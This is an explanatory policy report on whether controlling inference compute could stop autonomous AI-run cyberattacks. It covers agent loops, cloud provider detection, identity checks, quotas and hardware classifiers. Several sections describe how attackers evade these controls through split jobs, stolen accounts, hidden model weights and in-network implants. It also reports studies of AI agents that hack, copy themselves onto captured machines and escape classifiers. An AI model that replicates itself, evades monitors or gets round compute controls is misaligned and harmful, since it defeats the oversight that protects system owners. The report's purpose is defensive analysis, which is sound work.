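# Inference compute as a chokepoint for autonomous cyberattacks

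## What an AI-run cyberattack runs on

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, spy on or damage computer systems without their owners' permission. Until recently, people did the skilled work by hand, choosing a target, studying the response to each probe and typing the next command. AI models can now do much of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which, it said, the attackers had automated 80–90% of the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt the campaign was that autonomous.

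An AI model carrying out a cyberattack needs computing hardware for as long as the attack lasts, and much of the suitable hardware belongs to companies that rent it out. This has led to the proposal that defenders could stop AI-run attacks by controlling who gets computing power ("compute") and cutting attackers off from it. Whether that could work depends on how a model runs and who owns the machines it runs on.

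### From a trained model to an attack agent

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing nodes, joined by connections that each have a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces useful output. The developer then stores the weights in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model on suitable hardware. Some developers keep the files private, while others release what are called open-weight models by publishing the files for anyone to download.

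Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute is the processing power this takes. The model takes in text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and produces its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the hardware works through the model's weights again, performing roughly two arithmetic operations per weight in use, so a model that uses 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token. Training is a separate and much larger job, which the developer has already paid for before any attacker uses the model.

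Large AI models run slowly on ordinary processors, so they are run on AI chips. Most of these are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were developed from computer graphics chips and do many simple calculations in parallel. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that is the usual standard for comparison, cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. An AI chip at full load draws about as much power as a microwave oven.

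Memory matters as much as speed, because a model's weights have to fit in the chips' memory. A model of 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least five H100s and in practice a server with eight. A model of 7 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card. The amount of hardware an attacker needs therefore depends mainly on how capable a model the attack requires.

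On its own, a model only generates text from text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "AI agent" only for an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out tasks with many uncertain steps and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. A program around the model lets it act. In an attack agent, that program gives the model tools (a network scanner, a command line, a web browser), a description of the target and a record of everything that has happened so far.

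When a scan of the target's network finishes partway through an attack, the program adds the scanner's output to the record. The output lists addresses and the services that answer at each, including, in this example, an out-of-date web server. The program sends the whole record to the model. The model's "decision" is just the text it writes back, a few lines of reasoning followed by a request in a fixed format that names a tool, its settings and the address to use it on. The program recognises the format, runs the tool and adds the result, which may be only an error message, to the record. It then sends the record back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model reports success, the program reaches some limit or somebody intervenes.

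The model needs an inference call between any two actions. If the hardware running the model becomes unavailable, the loop stops at the next call, but anything the agent has already planted on the victim's machines stays there and may keep working.

The loop also uses more inference than its visible output suggests, because the model rereads a growing record at every step. If each step adds *k* tokens, the model takes in *k* tokens at the first step, 2*k* at the second and so on, for a total of *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. With 1,000 tokens a step and 100 steps, that comes to about 5 million tokens for a record only 100,000 tokens long. Operators reduce the work by saving intermediate results and summarising old material, so the formula gives an upper estimate. Compute also affects how capable the agent is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many recent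 gains in capability have come from letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. An attacker with limited compute may therefore have a less capable agent as well as a slower one.

### Three machines, often in three places

An AI-run attack involves three machines: one that runs the model, one that sends the attack traffic, and the victim's. Accounts of these attacks often don't distinguish between them. The machine that runs the model holds the weights and has the GPUs. The one that sends the attack traffic runs the scanner and opens connections to the target. It needs no GPU, so a cheap rented server or a hijacked home router will do.

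The victim's logs record the address of the machine that sent the traffic, which usually doesn't show where the model runs. If a defender blocks that address or persuades a hosting company to shut the server down, the attacker loses one relay, but the model can continue through another. The company whose GPUs run the model may see no attack traffic, because its machines exchange only text with the customer. One large cloud can host all three machines in the accounts of three different customers, so it is unclear which machine is meant when a report says an attack "came from" that cloud.

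An attacker might also run a small model directly on the victim's computer instead of on a remote host. But even a small compressed model takes up several gigabytes, while ordinary malware often takes up a few megabytes or less, and running the model puts a noticeable load on the processor. Controls on inference compute apply to whichever machine runs the model.

### Three ways to run the model

The simplest way to run a model is through a model API, a service that takes in a customer's text and returns the model's response. The weights stay on the supplier's machines. The supplier is either the model's developer or a cloud company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the largest clouds all host such services, both for models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and for open-weight models. Because the supplier's hardware processes every token, the supplier can technically inspect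 an attack's scan results, reasoning and commands. Whether it does depends on its monitoring and privacy terms. It can also refuse a single request, close an account or withdraw the model from all customers.

An attacker who holds a model's weights doesn't need the API and can run the model on GPUs rented from a giant cloud company or a small rental firm. These compute providers see much less than an API provider would. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists what they collect, based on interviews with six commercial providers and on published privacy policies. They have the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, though a customer can fake much of this. They also know which hardware the customer rented and for how many hours, which a customer can hardly falsify. They measure power draw and the traffic between machines, and some also record how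 hard each chip is working. By design, they do not normally see the customer's code or data.

Compute providers' power to act is similarly limited. Heim and colleagues rated closing accounts "highly feasible", since providers already do it, but judged it impossible to block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider could therefore know that an account had kept eight GPUs busy for three weeks without knowing that they were producing code for break-ins. The paper was also about customers with thousands of chips, and it proposed filtering by scale and ignoring the vast majority of jobs. Providers collect the same usage data on a customer with eight chips, but that customer is far harder to pick out.

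The remaining option is to run the weights on hardware that the attacker owns or has hijacked. Once hardware is sold, the seller may know who bought it but can't monitor the machine or shut it off. Eight H100s cost $272,000 at their release price, excluding the server. A casual criminal couldn't afford that, but a state or a successful extortion gang easily could. If the hardware is hijacked, its owner is unwittingly supplying the compute and can detect the unexplained load, if anyone checks, and shut the machine down.

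| Way of running the model | Who supplies the compute | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model API | The model's developer or a cloud | Account and payment details; all text in and out | A request, an account, or the model for everyone |
| Self-hosting on rented hardware | A compute provider | Account and payment details; hardware, hours, power draw, network traffic; normally not code or data | The account and its machines, but not one particular model |
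| Self-hosting on owned hardware | The attacker | An outside seller sees nothing after the sale | An outside seller can switch off nothing |
| Self-hosting on stolen hardware | The unwitting owner | Unexplained load and power use | The machine, once the owner notices |

Theft also complicates the upper rows. In LLMjacking, an attacker uses stolen credentials or hijacked servers to run AI models at someone else's expense. If the credentials belong to a paying customer of an API or cloud provider, the account shows that customer's real name and good payment history, so it doesn't identify the attacker.

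Attackers who self-host must use a somewhat weaker model, because they can only run weights that have been published or stolen. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. But the developer cannot recall a self-hosted model, and its safeguards are easier to remove.

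### Who holds the hardware

By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. To add up chips of different strengths, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. On this measure, it estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns the most, around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The 29% not owned by these five companies is split among Chinese companies, specialist rental firms such as CoreWeave, and the few AI developers with their own data centres, with a sizeable remainder that Epoch AI can only label "Other".

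These figures are shares of ownership, which is a poor guide to who rents compute to whom. Meta owns a great deal of compute and has no cloud business. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out again to its own customers, so there may be two contracts between a machine's owner and its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceX has begun to rent some of its data-centre capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. None of the figures gives the share that a new customer with a payment card could rent at short notice, which matters most here.

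AI compute is divided even more unevenly by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18% to all other countries. Smuggling makes the Chinese figures less certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total.

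The stock of AI chips is growing fast, and the compute in the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. By the figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for the long, tool-using jobs that agents do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, the usual measure, grew 2.6-fold. Inference also depends on memory and on the links between chips, which H100-equivalents leave out.

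An attacker can need very little compute compared with these totals. A server with eight H100s is enough to run one copy of a large open-weight model. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 218,000 such servers, and the median estimate for smuggled chips would fill more than 80,000. An attacker who wants to run thousands of agents at once needs far more than one server, but a small fraction of the 29% of compute outside the five giants' share would be more than enough for a single campaign, so their 71% share is less informative than it looks for an attack of that size.

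### Four tests of a chokepoint

For defenders, a chokepoint is an input that attackers need, that few sources supply, and that defenders can detect in use and withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for treating compute this way, arguing that it is exceptionally important to the most advanced models, that it can be detected and measured, that people can be denied access to it, and that its supply chain is very concentrated. A chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy.

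They had in mind large-scale AI, which uses thousands of chips in a data centre. They expected small-scale uses that could still pose major risks to need other approaches, and one of the guardrails they recommended was to exclude small-scale compute from such controls entirely. An attack agent running on eight GPUs is small-scale, so the tests need to be restated for it.

The attack must *need* the input, meaning that it would fail, or become much slower or weaker, without it. An AI-run attack clearly needs some compute, but if a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card can carry out the attack, millions of people have the necessary compute at home.

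Inference compute is a chokepoint only if few independent sources would serve the attacker. A source with a tiny share of world capacity counts as much as a large one if it has eight GPUs to spare.

*Visibility* requires that someone in a position to act can tell the attacker's use from everyone else's. A power reading that shows inference is running is not enough when thousands of honest customers produce the same reading.

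*Ability to deny.* That party must also be able to end the attacker's access soon enough to matter. How effective this is depends on the time to cut-off, which is how long the attacker can use a source before losing it, and on displacement, which is the attacker's move from the closed source to one that is still open.

All four conditions have to hold at the same point in the supply chain, which is harder than meeting each one separately. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, so there are very few sources at the manufacturing stage, but TSMC cannot see what a chip is doing three years later or turn it off. A GPU rental firm can monitor usage and close an account, but the customer can go to a competitor. The company behind a leading model API comes closest to meeting all four, since it sees the text itself and can stop it at any moment, but attackers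 depend on that API only while open-weight models are not good enough for the job.

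## The argument from dependency: when a necessary input can be controlled

An attack agent needs an inference call before every action, so whoever can withhold inference should be able to stop it. In March 2026 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues. The report covers agents that could run a campaign for weeks or months without supervision, doing the work of about ten experienced hackers with up to $1 million to spend. It recommends tighter control over compute because such an agent cannot function without it.

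The argument has three premises: an attack agent can act only by calling its model, the model can run only on suitable hardware, and someone other than the attacker can find that hardware and stop the attacker from using it. If all three are true, that other party can disable the agent. The first two premises are claims about technology and are mostly right. The third depends on markets, detection and speed, not just on the technology.

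### What stops when the model stops

Ee and colleagues write that without compute, an agent is "dormant code", unable to process information or carry out operations. They compare its need for compute to a living thing's need for energy. By contrast, Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that AI cyber agents don't face the limits of an armed robot, which soon runs out of fuel and ammunition if it escapes its operators' control. That is a fair description of an ordinary computer worm, which needs so little processing that almost any infected machine can run it, but an agent driven by a large model depends on a supply of compute.

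"Dormant" still overstates the effect of a cut-off. Backdoors that the agent has already installed stay in place, and an attacker can have the model do its work beforehand. Ee and colleagues themselves suggest that a model could write 10,000 to 50,000 lines of code in advance to cover the situations likely to arise in an attack, so that the attacker sends in only the code. This approach uses inference compute only before the attack, when no victim has noticed anything. The program would probably cope badly with a network it was not written for.

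The premise is therefore strongest for long campaigns against unfamiliar, defended networks, which are the kind Ee and colleagues have in mind. It is much weaker for a quick break-in, because an attack that needs only forty minutes of inference is unaffected if the provider closes the account the next morning.

### A small program inside, a large model outside

Conventional malware has no comparable dependency because the whole program travels to the victim. Ee and colleagues put the weights of a large, leading open-weight model at about 150 to 800 GB. That is between 40,000 and 220,000 times the size of WannaCry, the worm that spread ransomware around the world in 2017. Some of the sizes they list are these:

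| File | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B, a large open-weight model | 812 GB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a mid-sized coding model, compressed | 19.9 GB |
| Mistral-7B, a small model, compressed | 3.8 GB |
| Malware of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group | 6.25 MB |
| WannaCry | 3.6 MB |
| Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment | 0.5 MB |

Over a connection of one gigabit per second, WannaCry takes about three hundredths of a second to copy, while 800 GB of model weights takes nearly two hours. A large model also needs GPUs at the destination, and using them may draw attention. Ee and colleagues think a skilled attacker could split the weights and hide the pieces among other large files in a company that moves a lot of data. Defenders would still have more to look for than with ordinary malware.

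These sizes give attackers a reason to split the agent in two. The model can stay on the attacker's own infrastructure for work on the open internet, such as scouting a target or sending deceptive emails. Inside the victim's network, the attacker installs an implant, a small program that gathers information and runs tools. The implant sends what it finds to the model outside, which works out the next step and sends back a command. Human hackers have long controlled their malware through similar connections, but now the commands come from a model on a GPU server.

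This division gives defenders two places to interrupt the attack. A company that blocks the implant's connection protects itself, but the model can go on attacking others. Shutting down the model stops every implant that depends on it, including those in networks whose owners haven't noticed the attack. This is the best reason to target the compute as well as defend each network.

### From necessary to controllable

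An input can be necessary for an attack but useless for preventing it. Attackers need electricity as much as they need compute, but police do not try to stop cybercrime by controlling the electricity supply, because electricity is available from any socket and a meter cannot distinguish a criminal's computer from a neighbour's.

Ee and colleagues acknowledge that to shut down an agent completely, defenders would have to detect its activity among legitimate AI workloads, tie it to particular machines, and act before it moved elsewhere. These are the tests of visibility and denial, and the agent's need for compute does not help defenders pass either. Ee and colleagues also expect a capable agent to keep backup copies that start only when the main ones fail.

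An attacker who depends on one company's model API has what Ee and colleagues call a single point of failure. They expect sophisticated attackers to avoid this dependency, with some exceptions. Open-weight models may not be good enough for the job. A poorly funded attacker may need a commercial model until it obtains its own hardware. Or an agent may run on a self-hosted model and call a stronger one only for the hardest work, such as writing a new exploit. If the provider closed that agent's account, the agent would keep running but be less capable.

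Ee and colleagues concede in a footnote to their recommendations that inference compute may stop being a meaningful bottleneck, even though agents will always need it. Compute could become more common, spread more widely around the world or be poorly defended, and agents could need less of it for the same work. The stock of AI chips is already growing fast, and Ee and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of two to three each year. If inference followed the same trend, an attack that needs eight H100s today would need one in two to three years. They also note that a single gaming GPU can run models that match the best models of six to twelve months earlier.

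How much this erosion matters depends on whether attackers need a fixed level of skill or an advantage over their opponents. Sastry and colleagues draw this distinction for the training of models. They argue that efficiency makes any given capability cheaper, but that the most capable models will probably still come from a few developers as long as greater scale keeps improving performance. What cyberattackers need depends on the target. Breaking into a server that nobody has updated for three years takes a fixed level of skill, and the compute for it will only get cheaper. Against a bank that uses the newest models to find and repair its own weaknesses, last year's model may not be enough, and the attacker would again need the scarce kind of compute or somebody else's API.

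### What open weights change

Control through a few large companies also works only if attackers have to use them. Lee Alexander disputes that they do in *The Efficiency Shock in AI Governance* (2026). Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises the argument: highly capable open-weight models make this kind of control "partly obsolete" because people can now run them in far more places than a small number of clouds. Ansari agrees that a model on a private machine with no network supervisor is outside this control. There is no platform to check the user's identity or limit the number of requests.

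The short lag between open-weight and closed models strengthens the objection. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds*, even sceptical observers rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026.

The objection is sound, but it only partly undermines the argument. An attacker with open weights no longer depends on the model's developer but still needs a server full of GPUs. Because the attacker can choose who supplies that server, the objection mainly weakens the case that compute meets the requirement of having few sources. It weakens that case further each year as the necessary machine gets smaller.

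The usual reply is that partial control still makes attacks slower and more expensive. Ee and colleagues think this is the most feasible result in many cases, and that decisive disruption is more achievable before an agent has spread across many providers and countries. Partial control can also force attackers to use weaker models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models can already break into simple targets and copy themselves there, but that the leading models succeed substantially more often. An attacker with an open model may be able to compensate by making more attempts. If the model succeeds a quarter as often, it needs about four times as many attempts, and so roughly four times the inference if each attempt uses the same amount. Driving attackers off the best APIs thus increases their need for compute, so any control on compute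 hinders them more.

That cost will fall unevenly. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing AI in use, from identity checks to emergency shut-offs, against users of three levels of ability. Thirteen are rated adequate against low-ability users, six against medium-ability users and three against high-ability users. Identity checks drop from adequate to partial to inadequate as ability rises. None of the twenty is rated adequate against a state-level adversary that runs the service itself. The ratings are one author's judgements, based on the products of four commercial suppliers, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. The pattern is still believable, because controls on commercial platforms mostly stop people who have few alternatives.

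Partial control can also make the remaining attackers harder to find. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting access to open-weight models alone moves the problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. Gomes compares the models to encryption software, which spreads as a file, and proposes controlling the hardware instead, starting with voluntary features in the next generation of chips. This would not change the roughly 20 million AI chips already shipped. Chip-based control is also subject to the erosion described above, because developers can train smaller models to imitate larger ones and get comparable abilities from much less compute (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

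Whether it is worth displacing attackers depends on what they lose by moving. An attacker who leaves a closely monitored API for an obscure compute rental firm loses access to a better model, but defenders can no longer see the text the attacker sends and receives. If the weaker model can do the job just as well, the move hurts only the defenders.

### Sources gained and sources lost

A cut-off also achieves little if the attacker can replace what it loses. Ee and colleagues expect agents to treat stolen accounts as consumables, working through dozens or hundreds at once and continually acquiring more. A simple model shows what defenders would have to do about that. It is an illustration, and none of its figures are measurements. A "source" is any account or machine on which the attacker can run inference:

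working sources = sources gained per day × average days each survives

| Sources gained per day | Average survival | Working sources |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 days | 60 |
| 20 | 6 hours | 5 |
| 240 | 6 hours | 60 |
| 20 | 50 minutes | 0.7 |

An attacker who gains 20 sources a day and keeps each for three days has 60 working at any time. If defenders cut the average survival to six hours, that number falls gradually to five. If every source is equally likely to fail in any given hour, about 25 are still working six hours after the change and six after a day.

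The formula gives a long-run average. It assumes that the attacker gains sources at a steady rate, however many it loses, and that all sources are equally useful from the moment the attacker gets them. Each assumption can fail in ways that help either the defenders or the attacker.

Whether a drop from 60 sources to five stops an attack depends on how many sources it needs. A campaign that runs fifty agents at once, each on its own source, would have to shrink by nine-tenths. An attacker who needs only one source would hardly notice, because if new sources arrive at random times, an attacker with an average of five has none for only about ten minutes a day. To leave that attacker without a source half the time, defenders would have to cut the average time a source survives to about 50 minutes. Compute control should therefore limit the scale of AI-run attacks much sooner than it prevents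 a single patient attack.

Faster cut-off helps more than the formula suggests when a new source takes time to set up. If the attacker must spend nearly two hours copying 800 GB of weights to each rented server, copying takes up less than 3% of the source's lifetime when it lasts three days, about 30% when it lasts six hours, and almost all of it when it lasts two hours. Stolen access to a model API and servers that already hold the weights don't need this preparation. An attacker who keeps a copy of the agent's record elsewhere can resume on the next source almost where the agent left off, because a record of 100,000 tokens is well under a megabyte of text.

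Defenders also gain if many sources share a weakness. If 40 of the 60 sources are accounts that the attacker opened at one provider with the same forged documents, the provider can close all 40 in an afternoon once it discovers the forgery.

To offset faster cut-off, an attacker must replace lost sources proportionally faster. If sources survive six hours instead of three days, an attacker who was gaining 20 a day must gain twelve times as many, or 240 a day, to keep 60 running at once. Whether that is possible depends on what limits the attacker. An AI agent may be able to automate much of the labour of stealing passwords or inventing customers, but if the limit is the number of badly protected accounts in the world, the attacker will eventually run short.

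A stockpile has the same effect for a while, since providers are unlikely to notice stolen credentials that nobody is using. With 1,000 credentials in reserve and 20 more arriving daily, the attacker could keep 60 sources running for about four and a half days at the faster rate of loss. Defenders who judged the results in the first week could easily conclude that cutting sources off faster had achieved nothing.

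In the formula, stricter checks on new customers reduce the number of sources gained per day. Halving that number has the same effect as halving survival, and halving both leaves a quarter of the original total. Using both measures also helps because identity checks don't stop the use of an account stolen from a real customer, and rapid cut-off does little against an attacker with a large reserve.

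### When the victim supplies the compute

The dependency argument is weakest when the model runs inside the victim's network. No outside company then provides the compute, and the victim may have no connection to an outside model to block. Ee and colleagues call such a program an agentic implant. They envisage models of one to ten billion weights that make tactical decisions locally and keep working if the attacker loses contact. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on their report, adds that Google's threat researchers have already seen early versions of such AI-powered malware in use. However, "AI-powered" could also describe malware that sends prompts to a model hosted elsewhere.

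Ee and colleagues name some developments that would make these implants more practical. Ordinary laptops and phones may come to run small models routinely, which would make a hostile one less conspicuous. Developers may get better at training small models to do a few narrow tasks reliably. Attackers might also take over AI agents that a company has already installed, so they would not need to bring in their own model.

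For now, attackers have good reasons to keep the model outside the systems they attack. Small models generally perform much worse than large ones, many industrial control systems lack the hardware for even a small model, and defenders may obtain any model left on a victim's machine. An implant may also have to connect to the internet to fetch tools.

But the model does not have to run on every victim's machine. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that runs open-weight models on captured computers and works out a separate attack for each new target. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises their fifteen seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, in which the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The worm also read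 published warnings and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after its model's training ended. Captured machines with GPUs could supply inference to copies of the worm on machines without them, so a few well-equipped machines could support attacks on the rest.

Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing extra and that central safeguards, such as a provider's refusals or rate limits, are "structurally irrelevant". They are right about this design. Partial control would not raise the attacker's costs either, because the victims pay for the compute. But the experiment is better evidence that a worm can supply its own compute than that it could survive outside the lab, because the researchers used a deliberately vulnerable network and did not try to make the worm stealthy.

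The worm still depends on compute, in one respect more heavily than an attacker who rents it. In the model above, the attacker gains new sources at a steady rate regardless of how many it loses. A self-supplying worm uses its working sources to capture new ones, so each source must capture at least one replacement, on average, before it is lost. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each working source captures another every twelve hours. The worm spreads if sources survive for three days, because each captures six more, but dies out if they survive for six hours, because each captures only half of one on average.

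The same reduction in survival that left the renting attacker with five sources would eventually leave this attacker with none. But the administrators of the infected networks would have to achieve that reduction, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists familiar measures for them: dividing networks into segments, revoking stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and installing security updates.

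## How cloud providers could detect and cut off an attacker's AI

A cloud company can interfere with an attacker who rents or steals its computing power, because it decides who may open an account, measures what its machines are doing and can turn them off. In March 2024 Heim and colleagues described four roles that compute providers might play, and later proposals mostly build on their paper. A securer protects the models and data on its machines, and a record keeper stores information about who used which hardware. A verifier checks who its customers are and what they are doing, and an enforcer restricts or ends their access. Governments already use banks and airlines in much the same way.

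### A scheme built for large training runs

Heim and colleagues designed the scheme for companies that train the most powerful models. Their main example was a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. They estimated that a run of that size would occupy about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Very few customers could rent that much hardware, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly.

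An attacker who runs eight H100s for three weeks uses about 1/32,000 of that compute. A threshold low enough to catch this attacker would also catch many start-ups, research groups and hobbyists.

Record keeping carries over best from large training runs to small inference workloads. Providers bill every customer by hardware and time, and those records can help investigators trace an attack to an account afterwards. Closing an account also works as well for eight GPUs as for 60,000. Verification loses the most effectiveness, because it relied on providers having few customers to verify and on the distinctive traces that training leaves in the hardware.

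The scheme also leaves out companies that offer ready-made models, and therefore model APIs, where the supplier can see the most. One of its examples does fit an attack agent, since it says a provider might disable an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. But this is one of the controls on individual models that providers can't yet apply.

Ansari argues that the general idea of identity checks for training carries over to inference, since the same companies supply the hardware for both, but that nobody has worked out how to do it. Checks for training deal with large, identifiable customers who commit to long jobs, whereas checks for inference have to handle huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs. Fifteen of the twenty inference controls in Ansari's survey rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. That count reflects only whether the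 technology exists, and Ansari assesses separately how well it resists an attacker.

### Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity before or during service. The largest cloud providers require little more than proof of a working card or bank account to open an ordinary account. Business accounts also involve details such as a company registration or tax number.

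Cloud providers collect more information about customers than they ask for at sign-up. According to Heim and colleagues, they commonly record the customer's internet address, time zone, type of device and language settings. A provider can compare these details with the customer's name and payment card, and with accounts it has already closed. An attacker who opens ten accounts from one laptop may therefore lose all ten at once. Even if an attacker passes the checks, the recorded details can help the provider recognise the next attempt.

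The identity check fails against a convincing forgery, a stolen identity or a real person the attacker pays to sign up. It also doesn't stop an attacker who steals an account, because the account's owner has already passed it. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who really owns a company. Providers couldn't do that for everyone who wants a single GPU server, but they could ask new customers for stronger proof of identity when they first request one. People who only want to host a website would not face the extra check. Whether the law requires any of this varies by country.

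### Quotas and meters

A quota caps the hardware that one account can rent. If a new account could rent only one server with eight GPUs, an attacker who wanted fifty servers would need fifty accounts, and each would have to pass the KYC identity check. Quotas thus make these checks more useful against large operations, but barely affect an attacker who needs only one server. A thief who takes over an established account gets whatever quota its owner has built up.

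Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has carried out. The simplest version needs only billing data:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Eight of them running at 34% of that peak, the share Heim and colleagues assume for training, perform about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations in a day. That is enough for the 100-billion-weight model described earlier to process roughly 1.2 billion tokens, or more than 200 attacks at 5 million tokens each, as in the earlier example. The real number would be lower because inference often achieves a much smaller share of the peak, especially when the model is writing rather than reading.

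More precise versions count the computations each chip performs or the data moving in and out of its memory. Either way, the provider learns how large an operation could be but nothing about its purpose.

Customers can also split their work into smaller jobs to stay under reporting limits, as criminals do with large bank deposits, and Heim and colleagues expect some to do so. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart advise assuming that jobs from apparently unrelated cloud customers may belong to one actor, who can run them at the same time or one after another.

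Inference is much easier to split than training. The machines in a large training run have to exchange data constantly, and a provider can see that traffic. Fifty attack agents on fifty rented servers don't need to exchange any data, so an attacker can rent each server from a different company with only some inconvenience.

### What the hardware reveals

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a customer is running from signals such as power draw, memory use and network traffic, without needing access to the customer's code or data. The usual method is to run many known jobs, record their signals and train a program, called a classifier, to tell the jobs apart.

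When Heim and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, the best classifiers could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. They doubted this accuracy would hold in a working data centre, because researchers had mostly generated the data themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if the provider reported suspects to a regulator.

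Detection has since improved, particularly against customers who try to hide what they are doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, power draw and memory use, sampled once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training.

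Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to evade the classifier. In the last round, the evader had full knowledge of the previous version and could, for example, train only while a copy of it rated the chance of training below 30%. Such tricks escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier, it caught every disguise it had been trained on, but only 43–87% of cases that used a new one.

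A sensor outside the chip can do similar work without relying on the chip's own readings. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights. Training was hardest to detect when it was disguised by mixing small updates into long stretches of inference. The classifier caught this disguise 48–88% of the time if it had not seen it before, and at least 98% of the time once they added a rule to detect the dip.

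These results are good for detecting hidden training, but they don't transfer to attack agents. Training differs physically from inference because it has to update the weights and, as Rahman and Tajdari point out, takes about three times as much computation per token. A customer can hide those differences only by training more slowly, and the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. An attack agent runs only inference, so it has no such differences to hide. Neither study tested whether an attack can be distinguished from ordinary inference.

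The closest published result comes from WAVE, a system that sorts inference jobs by model family. Rahman and Tajdari cite an accuracy of 87–93%. WAVE relies on a detailed debugging tool that adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Even if the tool were faster, knowing the model family would help little, because attackers and honest programmers can use the same open-weight model.

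### Why an attack looks like ordinary work

A GPU multiplies the same weights whether the text is a recipe or a plan for a break-in. The length of the text affects timing, power and memory use, but an attack agent's activity follows much the same pattern as a coding agent's, because both run the same loop of model calls and tool use. A coding agent that searches a program for bugs and then tests them might even produce the same text as an attack agent for hours.

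Professional security testers are even harder to distinguish from attackers, because they use the same methods on real companies. Unlike criminals, they have the target's permission, but that is set out in a contract between the tester and the target, which measurements from a chip can't show. A provider that could read the text would have a better chance of telling them apart, but it would also be reading its honest customers' text. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs does.

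Network traffic can reveal an attacker if the scanner runs on the same rented machine as the model. The provider can then see connections to thousands of unfamiliar addresses, a well-known sign of abuse that isn't specific to AI. If the scanner runs elsewhere, the GPU server exchanges only a modest amount of encrypted text with one or two addresses, as a server running a private chatbot might.

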